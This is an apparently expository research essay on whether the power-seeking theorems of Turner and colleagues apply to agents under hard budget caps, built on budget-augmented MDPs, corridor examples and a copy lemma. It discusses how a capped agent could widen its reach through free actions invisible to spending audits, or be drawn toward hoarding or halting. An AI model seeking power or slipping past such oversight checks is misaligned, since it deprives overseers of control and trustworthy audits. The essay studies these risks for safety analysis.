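# Power-seeking theorems in budget-augmented Markov decision processes

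## What the power-seeking theorems say and why spending caps raise a question

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that make decisions over time. They describe environments in which, for most of the goals an agent could have, the optimal move is the one that keeps more options open. The best known come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which later papers usually cite in its 2021 version. The theorems formalize an older idea called instrumental convergence, which is roughly that agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as staying in operation and holding resources.

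Suppose the agent has a spending cap. It starts with B units of something, such as money, computing time or paid calls to a tool. Some of its actions use up units, and no run may use more than B in total. Do the theorems that imply power-seeking still apply to this agent, and if so, what should we expect it to do? Perhaps most goals favour hoarding, since an unspent unit is itself an option. But spending can also open options, and units the agent never spends buy it nothing. The cap also doesn't limit actions that use no units, so an agent that can widen its reach through such actions may do so as much as it likes, and its spending records won't show it.

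The answer matters because a hard cap is one of the easiest safety limits to check. An overseer can add up the costs along a run and compare the total with B without knowing the agent's goals. Budgets are also a practical concern for developers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), for example, deals with agents that must stay within them. If a cap moves power-seeking elsewhere instead of reducing it, an agent can pass the check every time and the overseer will learn little from it.

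### States, policies and visit distributions

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Turner and colleagues start from an MDP without rewards, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a function T that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. They hold this environment fixed and study what happens as the reward function R, which assigns a number to each state, varies.

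A policy π picks an action in every state. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, rewards beyond the next step count for little. As γ goes to 1, only the average reward per step over the long run matters.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small deterministic environment. From the start, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. It can't return to the start from either room. Past its entrance, the right room has two states, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room also has two, L1 and L2, but the agent can stay only in L1. From L2 it has to go straight back to L1.

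The main tool is the visit distribution, a vector of the expected discounted time a policy spends in each state. For a policy π starting in state s, it is f(π, s) = Σ γ^t E[e(s_t)], where the sum runs over t ≥ 0, s_t is the state at step t, and e(s_t) is the vector with a 1 in the entry for s_t and 0 elsewhere. An agent at L1 has two such vectors available. It can stay forever, which gives e(L1)/(1−γ), or alternate between L1 and L2, which gives (e(L1) + γe(L2))/(1−γ²). An agent at R1 has three, because it can stay, alternate, or move to R2 and remain there.

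The value of a policy is the dot product of its visit distribution with the rewards. So for any reward on states, the set F(s) of all visit distributions available from s fully describes the agent's options there. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if it is never strictly best under any reward, and write F_nd(s) for the set of those that remain. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated, because staying at whichever has the higher reward is at least as good. In the left room, alternating is non-dominated because the agent has no other way to collect L2's reward repeatedly.

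### POWER

"Power" in these papers means the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn that into a number by averaging optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V_R(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s under R, and the expectation is over R drawn from D. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ goes to 1, where total value would otherwise tend to diverge.

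A simple case shows how the measure behaves. Suppose N end states lie one step away from s, an end state being one in which the agent can remain for ever, and suppose their rewards are independent draws from the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. The best plan is to walk to the highest-paying end state and stay. If M is the highest of the N rewards, then V_R(s, γ) = R(s) + γM/(1−γ), and the definition collapses to POWER = E[M]. The chance that M is at most x is x^N, because all N draws have to fall below x. Integrating 1 − x^N from 0 to 1 gives

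POWER = N/(N+1).

One end state gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. Turner and colleagues report the values 1/2 and 2/3 for their example environment; the general formula is derived here from their definition. The formula holds at every γ above 0 when the end states are one step away. If they are further away and the agent can't linger anywhere else, it holds at γ = 1, where rewards collected on the way no longer matter. For the left room, Turner and colleagues compute the POWER of L1 as (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which is 7/12 at γ = 1, between the 1/2 of shutdown and the 2/3 of R1.

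The formula flattens quickly as the number of reachable end states grows. If a spending cap put five of ten end states out of reach, POWER would fall only from about 0.91 to about 0.83, yet the agent would lose its best end state for half of all reward draws (both figures derived here). POWER is an average over reward draws, so it can barely change even when the best choice changes for many of them.

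POWER also depends heavily on D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives reward only in the shutdown state, then shutdown has the greatest POWER. To claim that one state "has more power" than another, we therefore need a way of comparing states that does not depend on a particular choice of D.

### Orbits, and what "most" means

The method is to consider a reward function together with all its rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A ghost stands to the left, so going left means immediate death. Going right can lead to either of two other final outcomes, a cherry or an apple. A utility function can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six different orders.

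| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |

These six functions form an orbit, the set of all reward functions obtained from one by permuting which states receive which rewards. Staying alive is the better choice in four of the six. Any three distinct values would give the same count as 10, 5 and 0.

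Turner and colleagues define "most" by comparing counts within each orbit. For two quantities f₁ and f₂ that depend on the reward function (or on a distribution over reward functions), they write f₁ ≥most f₂ when every orbit has at least as many members with f₁ > f₂ as with f₁ < f₂. So "most reward functions" means at least half of every orbit, ties aside. The ratio is often higher than this minimum. In the Pac-Man case it is two to one, because swapping death's utility with the cherry's turns a death-favouring function into a life-favouring one, and swapping it with the apple's gives a different life-favouring one. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that n suitable permutations guarantee a ratio of at least n to 1.

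The vote is a count of permutations, not the probability that an actual agent has such a goal. It is disputed whether this count is informative about real agents at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it is not informative enough to support claims of existential risk. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

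### The results of 2021

All the theorems use one relation between sets of options. A set X contains a copy of a set X′ if some way of swapping states in pairs maps every element of X′ to an element of X. In the example environment, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the two visit distributions available at L1 into "stay at R1" and "alternate between R1 and R2". Both are among the three available at R1, so F(R1) contains a copy of F(L1).

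Proposition 6.6 compares states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then

POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ)

for every γ from 0 to 1 and every distribution D with bounded support. If s also has a non-dominated option that the copy leaves out, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In words, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.

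The reason is short enough to give, here for optimal value under a single reward function and γ strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose R makes s′ the better place to be, so that V_R(s′) > V_R(s). Let R^φ be R after the swap φ. Whatever the agent could earn from s′ under R, it can earn from s under R^φ, because s has a copy of every option that counts. For the same reason it can earn no more from s′ under R^φ than it could from s under R. Together,

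V_{R^φ}(s) ≥ V_R(s′) > V_R(s) ≥ V_{R^φ}(s′).

Every reward function that favours s′ thus has a distinct partner in the same orbit that favours s, so at least as many functions in the orbit favour s as favour s′. This argument requires that the swap carry whole visit distributions, including their timing, from one state to the other, and that the swapped reward functions count as members of the orbit.

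Proposition 6.9 concerns actions rather than states. Let F_a be the set of visit distributions available when the agent takes action a in state s, define F_a′ the same way for a′, and suppose F_a contains a copy of F_a′. The proposition has two parts with separate conditions.

- If the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most distributions of bounded support, at every γ from 0 to 1.
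- If the only way from s to any state reachable after a or a′ is to take one of those two actions (or an action with the same transition probabilities), then P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ) at every γ from 0 to 1, where P_D(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal at s for a reward function drawn from D.

The reverse inequalities fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1 if F_a contains a non-dominated option that is not in the copy of F_a′. In the example environment, going right is better than going left for most reward functions at every discount rate.

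Comparing going right with shutting down is harder. An agent that shuts down stays in the same state at every later step, but an agent that enters either room must first spend one step in an entrance where it cannot stay. Because of that step, when γ is strictly between 0 and 1, no swap of states turns the shutdown vector into one available from either room (derived here from the visit distributions that Turner and colleagues list). Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries behind Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 are hard to satisfy, and they use average reward for many familiar environments.

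At γ = 1, only long-run behaviour counts. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1−γ and letting γ go to 1 gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution and write RSD(s) for the set of those available from s. RSD_nd(s) contains the ones that are strictly best for some reward function.

Theorem 6.13 takes two sets D₁ and D₂ of these long-run distributions, both inside RSD(s). It has two conditions. D₁ must contain a copy of D₂, and no distribution in D₁ or D₂ may share a state with any member of RSD_nd(s) that lies outside both sets. Then

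P(D₁, average) ≥most P(D₂, average),

where P(D₁, average) is the probability that some policy maximising average reward ends up in D₁. The reverse inequality fails if D₁ has a member in RSD_nd(s) that the copy of D₂ leaves out. Put plainly, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final arrangements.

Corollary 6.14 is the special case that most discussions of shutdown rely on. Suppose that from s the agent can reach and stay forever in state x or in at least one other state. Then for most reward functions, ending up in a state other than x is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in x. If there are three or more such states, including x, the reverse does not hold. In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen that follows an immediate death is one such state, and the player can reach thousands of others by staying alive.

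The corollary is about where the agent settles, so an optimal agent may still pass through x on the way to somewhere else. Shutdown is an exception only because the agent can't leave it.

Neither average-reward result determines which action the agent takes on the way to a long-run outcome, and the action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, at γ = 1 and with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another leads to a state with POWER 2/3. The action leading to the lower-POWER state is optimal with probability 2/3, and the other with probability 1/3. Every long-run outcome worth having from the lower-POWER state is also available from the higher-POWER state, but for most reward functions going through the higher-POWER state is a detour. This distinction is easy to miss with budgets,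 where a proof that holding more money raises POWER would not by itself show that most reward functions make it optimal to save.

### What the theorems assume, and the missing result

All four statements assume a finite, fully observable MDP, rewards that depend on states, and optimal policies. The first version of the theory covered only deterministic environments and agents that do not discount, with rewards drawn independently for each state. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* describes an early extension to stochastic environments and discounting agents, which still assumed an optimal agent and a finite, fully observable environment. Turner and Tadepalli have since extended the theory beyond optimal agents.

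None of the four statements mentions a constraint, and they deliberately leave out resources. Earlier formal work assumed that utility functions depend on "resources" and showed that most such functions reward control over the future. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calls that dependence a big assumption and instead uses arbitrary rewards over the states of an MDP. In that 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, for γ close to 1, optimal policies will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Anyone who cites the theorems for the claim that a capped agent will hoard its budget is relying on something like this conjecture, since no theorem in the paper establishes that claim.

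A spending cap also complicates the theorems' setup. The set F(s) contains the visit distributions of all policies, where a policy is any assignment of actions to states. Under a hard cap, whether an action is allowed depends on how much the agent has already spent, which the state may not record. The usual remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state, so that a policy maps pairs of state and remaining budget to actions, as in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020). The enlarged model is again an MDP, and if it is finite, the theorems hold for it unchanged, but it is much less clear whether they imply anything useful about spending.

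Nobody seems to have published the answer. Six searches in 2026, five of preprints and one of the open web, found no paper that connects the power-seeking theorems to constrained or budgeted MDPs. A search this small can miss things, but most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 model, as Thorstad points out, so a result on budgets would probably cite it and be fairly easy to find. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combines the 2021 and 2022 papers with about a hundred pages of additional theorems, and none of its section titles mentions constraints or budgets. *The Veto Variable* (2026) comes close by treating human override as a cost term, but the formal results it reviews include the 2021 theorems, the 2022 extension and a software toolchain for measuring power-seeking incentives in simulated environments, none of which is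 a theorem about a spending cap.

More abstract work gives some reason to expect only a partial answer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent instrumental goal ranks all the options an agent might face, and many pairs of options go unranked. According to the paper, such results are likely to be more predictive where agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power, which a spending cap is usually meant to remove.

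*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work the searches found, though it has a budget but no vote over reward functions. The agent's state is its remaining budget. Rewards add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the process stops when it reaches zero. In the paper's example, an AI assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme one, with expected rewards of 1, 7 and 4.5. An unconstrained agent picks the moderate answer. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the agent cannot lose more than 10, so outcomes worth −20 and −100 both count as −10, and the expected rewards become 1, 8 and 9. The agent then picks the extreme answer, even though the person it works for may bear the full loss. When more rounds remain, the agent also has a reason to be cautious, because running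 out of budget would end the process.

So a budget written into the state can change what an optimal agent does, in either direction. But Jarne Ornia and colleagues study how the budget changes behaviour under a fixed reward function. Their budget is also accumulated reward, so the agent values it by construction. In the capped problem, the budget only gives the agent permission to act. Determining whether most reward functions make it worth keeping requires applying the 2021 theorems to the enlarged model.

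## How a remaining budget is folded into the state

Start with an ordinary finite MDP and put a price on every action. Taking action a in state s costs c(s, a) units, where c(s, a) is a whole number that is never negative. (Prices in dollars and cents become whole numbers once the unit is a cent.) The agent begins with B units. The enlarged model, a budget-augmented MDP, has a state for every pair (s, b), where s is an original state and b is the number of units the agent has left, from 0 to B. It works as follows:

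- In (s, b), the agent may take action a only if the highest cost that a could incur is at most b.
- When the agent takes a, the original state changes to s′ with the same probability as before, and the budget falls from b to b − c, where c is the cost the agent actually paid.

If the cost of an action can vary, write C(c | s, a) for the probability that it comes to c. As long as the cost and the next state are independent, the chance of moving from (s, b) to (s′, b − c) is

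T(s′ | s, a) · C(c | s, a).

The budget is a hard cap because the first rule uses an action's highest possible cost. Suppose an action costs nothing nine times out of ten and 3 units otherwise. Its average cost is only 0.3 units, but an agent with 2 units left cannot take it, because it could cost 3. The closest published version is in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024), which counts the units spent instead of the units left and fixes the number of steps in advance.

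The enlarged model has |S|(B + 1) states, where |S| is the original number of states and B is the initial budget. With 100 original states and a budget of 20, it has 2,100. Separate budgets for money, computing time and paid calls, for example, would give |S|(B₁ + 1)(B₂ + 1)(B₃ + 1) states. With 20 units in each budget, the same 100 states become 926,100 (derived here).

The budget never rises, and every action that isn't free uses at least one unit, so a run contains at most B such actions. After the last of them, the agent takes only free actions. The starting budget is part of the starting state, so a model built for B = 20 also describes the agent under every smaller cap. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues used this property in *Sauté RL* (2022), where they trained policies with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. At budgets of 40 and 80, these policies kept to the cap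 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60.

### Dead ends and free actions

An agent that never exceeds its remaining budget at any step can still get stuck. In the left room of the example environment, the agent can stay in L1 but must leave L2 immediately. Suppose staying uses no budget and each move uses one unit. An agent at L1 with one unit left can move to L2, but it then has no budget for the required move back, and the model has no next state for it.

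One remedy is to look ahead. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, define the minimal budget k*(s, a) as the smallest budget with which the agent can take a in s and still be able to avoid overspending for ever after. They consider costs of 0 or 1 and show that

k*(s, a) = max over s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum covers every next state that has a positive probability, and d(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can cost a unit and 0 if it can't. The maximum is there because the agent has to be safe under the worst luck, and the minimum because it can choose the cheapest way to continue. In the left room, staying at L1 needs a budget of 0, going back from L2 needs 1, and going from L1 to L2 needs 2 (derived here). If the agent takes only actions with k*(s, a) ≤ b, it never gets stuck.

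A simpler remedy is to assume that every state has an action that uses no budget, such as waiting. McMahan and Zhu prove that the step-by-step rule then lets the agent reach exactly the pairs that some cap-respecting policy can reach. This assumption may not hold in every environment. If waiting also used a unit of budget, as it might for an agent that pays for electricity, an agent that ran forever would exhaust any budget.

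### Why the pair is enough to plan with

It isn't obvious that the remaining budget b is all an agent needs to remember about its spending. Castellano and colleagues first use an example to show that it needs to remember something. Their agent has one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward and uses one unit of budget, and going right ends the run. With a cap of five units, the best plan is to go left five times and then right. An agent that chooses based only on the state can't follow this plan, because the state is the same each time. If it has any chance of going left, it could go left six times and exceed the cap, so it has to go right immediately and earn nothing. McMahan and Zhu show that the loss from ignoring past spending can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

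When the state includes the remaining budget, policies that depend only on the current state and remaining budget do as well as policies that use the whole history. Castellano and colleagues prove this by matching complete histories in the original and enlarged models. We can calculate the budget at every step from a record of past costs, and we can recover each cost from the drop in the budget between steps. Every policy for the original model, including those that use the history, therefore corresponds to exactly one policy for the enlarged model. The two policies have the same expected reward, and either both can overspend or neither can.

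That proof assumes costs of 0 or 1 and runs that eventually end, whereas the power-seeking theorems concern runs that never end. The following argument, derived here, extends it. A plan has some possible run that breaks the cap if and only if it ever takes an action whose highest cost exceeds the remaining budget. The plans that respect a hard cap are therefore exactly the plans available in the enlarged model. In any finite MDP, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal among all plans, for both discounted and average reward.

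Experiments suggest that agents do better on some tasks when they can observe the remaining budget. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a double pendulum with a safety budget of 40, with and without the remaining budget in the state. The agents that couldn't observe it left much of the budget unused and did clearly worse at the task. In a simpler pendulum task, leaving it out did little harm. The researchers' explanation is that the test runs all started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at a given step was about the same each time and the agent had little to learn from it.

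In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) combine the enlarged state with lookahead. They calculate the lowest future cost achievable after each action and remove the action wherever that cost exceeds the remaining budget. Their method matched the optimal solution in a deterministic grid world. When transitions are random, they must replace exact subtraction of costs from the budget with another update, because their cap is on expected discounted cost. Under a hard cap, subtraction works whether or not transitions are random.

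### How hard the enlarged model is to solve

McMahan and Zhu prove that planning under a hard cap is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and fixed whole-number costs and rewards, although the model has only |S|(B + 1) states. Roughly, this means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of its description. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. At step i the agent either skips item i or takes it, which adds the item's value to the total reward and its weight to the total cost, so an optimal policy gives an optimal packing.

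The two facts are compatible because a budget can be much larger than the number of digits needed to write it. One million takes seven digits to write, but a budget of one million gives the model 1,000,001 layers. The difficulty comes from finely divided costs and large budgets. In one experiment by McMahan and Zhu, the agent had 15 steps, a budget of 15, and random fractional costs. Since it could take or skip each item, it could face up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 different totals, and the exact method needed about a minute. With whole-number costs, there would be at most 16 totals (derived here). Their approximate method, which rounds costs, solved problems with 100 steps in about two seconds but could overspend by up to 10 percent. Starting with a smaller budget can keep spending within the true cap, at some loss of reward.

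McMahan and Zhu show that with two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard. If waiting uses no budget, an agent can stay within all of them by only waiting (derived here), though finding a good policy can still be hard. This doesn't affect whether the power-seeking theorems apply, because they are about which policies are optimal, not how long it takes to find one.

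### Checking the theorems' assumptions

The 2021 theorems hold for any finite MDP of the kind Turner and colleagues define, so they apply to the budget-augmented model if it is one. The following checks, derived here, assume a hard cap, whole-number costs and free waiting.

- The sets of states and actions have to be finite. There are |S|(B + 1) pairs, and the cap adds no actions.
- Every state has to have the same list of actions. At first this fails, because the cap takes away actions that the agent can't afford. The repair is to keep such an action on the list and let it do exactly what waiting does. Turner and colleagues already allow for equivalent actions, meaning actions with the same transition probabilities. Visit distributions don't record which action the agent took, so a second way to wait adds nothing to F(s, b).
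- The next state may depend only on the current state and action. It does, because b and the cost of the action determine the next budget.
- Policies have to be deterministic and may look only at the current state. As shown above, the agent loses nothing by this once the state includes b.
- The agent has to observe the full state, so it needs to know its balance. If it doesn't, its problem is only partially observable and the theorems don't cover it.
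- Rewards have to attach to states. The states are now pairs, so a reward function may value the same place differently at different budgets, which affects what the vote counts.

The theorems apply as stated, but the construction doesn't guarantee the copies that their conclusions require. The cap makes one condition easier to meet. The part of Proposition 6.9 about POWER requires that the agent can't return to its current state after taking the less favoured action. This holds automatically if that action is certain to use some of the budget, because the agent never regains what it used.

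### The corridor

A small example, derived here, shows how the cap affects an agent's options. Three places, L, M and R, lie in a row. The agent starts at M with a budget of B = 2, and can move to a neighbouring place for 1 unit or wait for free. *Timing Is Everything* (Mguni, Sootla and colleagues, 2022) also studies a cap on the number of costly actions that leaves inaction free.

Without the cap, the agent can reach all three places from any of them. With independent uniform rewards on the places, the N/(N+1) formula gives L, M and R each a POWER of 3/4 at γ = 1. More generally, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is zero at γ = 1.

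Under the cap, stepping left from (M, 2) leads to (L, 1). The agent can then step back to M, but it arrives in (M, 0) and can never move again. It can reach three places from (M, 2), two from (L, 1), and only one from (M, 0), so its position alone doesn't show how many places it can still reach. If rewards depend only on position and not on the remaining budget, POWER at γ = 1 is as follows.

| Units left | At L | At M | At R |
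|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

POWER falls from 3/4 to 2/3 on the move from M to L, and then to 1/2 on the move back. These values hold at every γ above 0, because at each stage every place still reachable is at most one step away.

In every budget-augmented MDP, a move that uses some of the budget is irreversible, because the agent can't return to a pair with a higher budget. The bound on POWER differences therefore no longer applies to these moves. The cap also rules out any long-run routine that includes such a move. If each move in the left room uses one unit, for example, the agent can't alternate between L1 and L2 for ever.

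The table also shows that an extra unit of budget does not always raise POWER. From M, a single move reaches either end of the corridor, so a second unit leaves POWER unchanged. At L, the second unit makes R reachable and raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4.

### What happens when the budget runs out

In the design so far, an agent can't take an action that exceeds its remaining budget. In another natural design, the agent can attempt the action, but the overseer shuts it down before deducting the unit. No run exceeds the cap under either design. But shutdown puts the agent in a halt state H that it can never leave, and H is a new outcome to which a reward function can assign a high reward.

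A third design shuts the agent down as soon as it spends its last unit, much as the model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues ends the process at a budget of zero. The table compares the three designs in the corridor at γ = 1, with H's reward drawn in the same way as the places' rewards (derived here).

| Rule for running out | (M, 2) | (L, 1) | (M, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't take unaffordable actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
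| Trying an unaffordable action leads to H | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Spending the last unit leads to H | 4/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If attempting an action that exceeds the remaining budget leads to H, POWER rises in all three pairs, because the agent can end up in one more state. From (M, 2), it can end up in four states, and H is the best of them for a quarter of reward draws. An agent that maximises average reward under one of those draws will use both units and attempt a third move to be halted.

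If spending the last unit leads to H, the agent has to keep one unit to stay anywhere else. An agent in (L, 1) that prefers M to both L and H can no longer settle in M. A cap of B then works like a cap of B − 1 with an option to halt. Under many reward functions, this gives the agent a reason to save the last unit that it wouldn't have if it could keep running on an empty budget.

The orbits in the 2021 theorems permute the reward of H along with the other rewards, so the theorems do not cover a class of reward functions in which H's reward is fixed. One might still set it to zero on the grounds that nobody wants an agent to value being halted. The second row of the table then becomes identical to the first, and the third becomes 3/4, 1/2 and 0.

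Penalties for overspending raise a similar problem. Sootla and colleagues let the agent overspend but assign it an infinite cost from then on, and they prove that a policy which is optimal with a finite total cost is also optimal under the hard cap. For computation they use a large finite penalty instead. In the double-pendulum task, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but some of these runs reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons. Mguni and colleagues also use a large penalty. This is sensible for training an agent on one fixed task, but in the power-seeking theorems the penalty would be part of the reward function, so a permutation could move it from the overspent states to states where the agent is within budget. Some reward functions would also make overspending optimal despite a finite penalty.

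Ending an episode when the agent overspends can fail even to cap spending. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* uses this rule. McMahan and Zhu object that the agent keeps the reward already collected, which gives it an incentive to choose unsafe actions. For instance, an agent with one unit left could finish with a high-reward action that uses five. Forbidding actions that would exceed the remaining budget avoids this without adding an outcome or changing the rewards, but it requires that the agent always have at least one action within its budget.

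## Which reward functions the theorems count

In a budget-augmented MDP, the 2021 theorems also count the many reward functions that give the same room different rewards at different balances. One such function might give its highest reward for standing in the library with exactly 37 cents. But people who worry that a capped agent will hoard are usually thinking of goals about rooms, products or outcomes, for which money is only a means.

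A budget-blind reward function depends only on the original state, so R(s, b) = R(s) for every remaining budget b. Permuting rewards over state-budget pairs usually destroys this property, which is the main obstacle to using the theorems. Suppose R gives 1 in room x and 0 in room y, whatever the budget. If we swap the rewards of (x, 0) and (y, 0), the new function gives 1 in y when the agent has no budget left and 0 in y when it has one unit left. An agent with this goal that is in y with one unit left will want to get rid of that unit.

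Budget-blind functions are also a small minority in their own orbits. The corridor has three places and, with a budget of 2, nine place-budget pairs. A budget-blind function with three distinct values uses each value three times, so its orbit has 9!/(3! · 3! · 3!) = 1,680 members. Only 3! = 6 of these are budget-blind (derived here), so a majority result over the whole orbit gives very little information about them.

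### One dollar or a hundred cents

An example derived here shows how much this matters. An agent with one dollar starts in an entrance hall that it must leave. It can pay the dollar to enter room x or enter room y for free, and it can't leave either room. In y, the agent can't buy anything, but it can burn money. The agent maximises average reward (γ = 1), and rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution.

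If the budget is a whole number of dollars, the agent has three possible end states: (x, 0) if it pays, and (y, 1) or (y, 0) if it saves. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so saving is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

If the budget is in cents and the agent can discard one cent at a time, paying still leads to one end state, but saving leads to 101, from (y, 100) down to (y, 0). Saving is then optimal for 101/102 of reward functions. With k units to the dollar, the share is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which approaches 1 as the units get smaller.

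For budget-blind reward functions, burning money makes no difference. The agent just compares x with y, and saving is optimal half the time.

| What rewards can depend on | End states after paying | End states after saving | Share for which saving is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room and dollars left | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Room and cents left | 1 | 101 | 101/102 |
| Room only | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

So the predicted hoarding comes from counting each final balance as a separate end state. It isn't really hoarding, because in the version with cents, the agents that enter y finish with every balance from 0 to 100 equally often and burn 50 cents on average. Only 1 in 102 reward functions makes it optimal to keep the whole dollar. If the agent couldn't burn money, each choice would lead to a single end state, and the share of reward functions that favor entering y would fall back to 1/2.

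POWER has the same problem. With uniform rewards on pairs, the N/(N+1) formula gives an agent that has just entered y a POWER of 2/3 when the budget is in dollars and 101/102 when it is in cents. With uniform budget-blind rewards, the formula gives 1/2 in either unit, the same as for x (derived here).

None of this contradicts the theorems. Theorem 6.13 correctly implies that saving is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions on pairs. Turner and colleagues expect that theorem to apply widely because many environments factorise. For example, an agent's position may consist of a room number and a location within the room. A budget-augmented MDP also factorises into a place and a balance, and each extra balance adds end states to the count. The end states in y contain 101 copies of the single end state in x, so Turner and Tadepalli's stronger result guarantees odds of at least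 101 to 1 in favour of saving.

The 2/3 describes a population with no budget-blind agents, so it is not the probability that an arbitrary agent will save. Turner and colleagues prove that when rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, a "most" result becomes an ordinary comparison of probabilities, because permuting the states leaves the distribution unchanged. But if we draw rewards on pairs independently from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting a budget-blind function is zero, because two balances in the same room would have to receive exactly the same reward by chance.

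### Summing over the budget

The fix is to count only reward functions that don't depend on the budget and to permute only the original states. Turner and Tadepalli already allow such restrictions, because they define a parameter's orbit within a chosen set of parameters and keep only the permuted versions that remain in that set.

They also give an example where such a restriction weakens the result. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can stay in the first room or leave it to explore. Far more of the possible final screens require leaving than staying, so if each screen has its own reward, the guaranteed odds in favour of leaving are large. They then consider rewards that add up fixed values for four kinds of item, such as keys and swords, and permute only those four values. For a learning algorithm that can explore three more rooms, they argue that swapping the values of the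 key and the sword is enough to make the agent leave. This guarantees only that at least as many assignments of values favour leaving as staying.

For budgets, we can build the restriction into the visit distributions (the construction and lemma below are derived here). Take a policy that starts in (s, b), and let f(s′, b′) be the discounted time it spends in the pair (s′, b′). Add up the time spent in each place, whatever the balance:

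g(s′) = Σ f(s′, b′), where the sum runs over b′.

For a budget-blind reward function, the value of the policy is Σ g(s′)R(s′), summed over places, so it depends on the policy only through the vector g. Let G_a be the set of vectors g for all policies that take action a in (s, b). It describes the visits to places that the budget allows after the agent takes a. The budget still determines which vectors are in G_a, but two policies that differ only in how much budget they leave unspent now have the same vector and count once.

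In the unit example, all the ways of burning money in y have the same summed vector. At γ = 1, where we use long-run shares of time instead of discounted time, paying gives only the vector e(x) and saving gives only e(y).

**Copy lemma (derived here).** Let a and a′ be two actions available in (s, b), and let φ be a permutation that swaps original states in pairs. Suppose φ maps every vector in G_a′ to a vector in G_a. If a′ is strictly better than a under a budget-blind reward function R, then a is strictly better than a′ under φ·R.

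The proof applies the 2021 swapping argument to summed vectors. Let V_a(R) denote the most the agent can earn under R after taking a, which is the largest dot product of R with any vector in G_a. Because G_a contains the image of every vector in G_a′, V_a(φ·R) ≥ V_a′(R). Applying this inequality to φ·R gives V_a′(φ·R) ≤ V_a(R), because swapping twice changes nothing. So if V_a′(R) > V_a(R), then V_a(φ·R) > V_a′(φ·R).

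Since φ moves whole places, φ·R is still budget-blind, and different reward functions have different images. So in every orbit of budget-blind reward functions, at least as many members favour a over a′ as favour a′ over a. The lemma holds for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, and also for average reward if we use long-run shares of time.

The summing matters because an action that costs money leaves the agent with a different balance from one that is free. In the unit example, swapping x with y while keeping balances fixed turns (x, 0) into (y, 0), but an agent that has just entered y is in (y, 1). Once we ignore the balances, x and y are copies of each other, and the vote is a tie.

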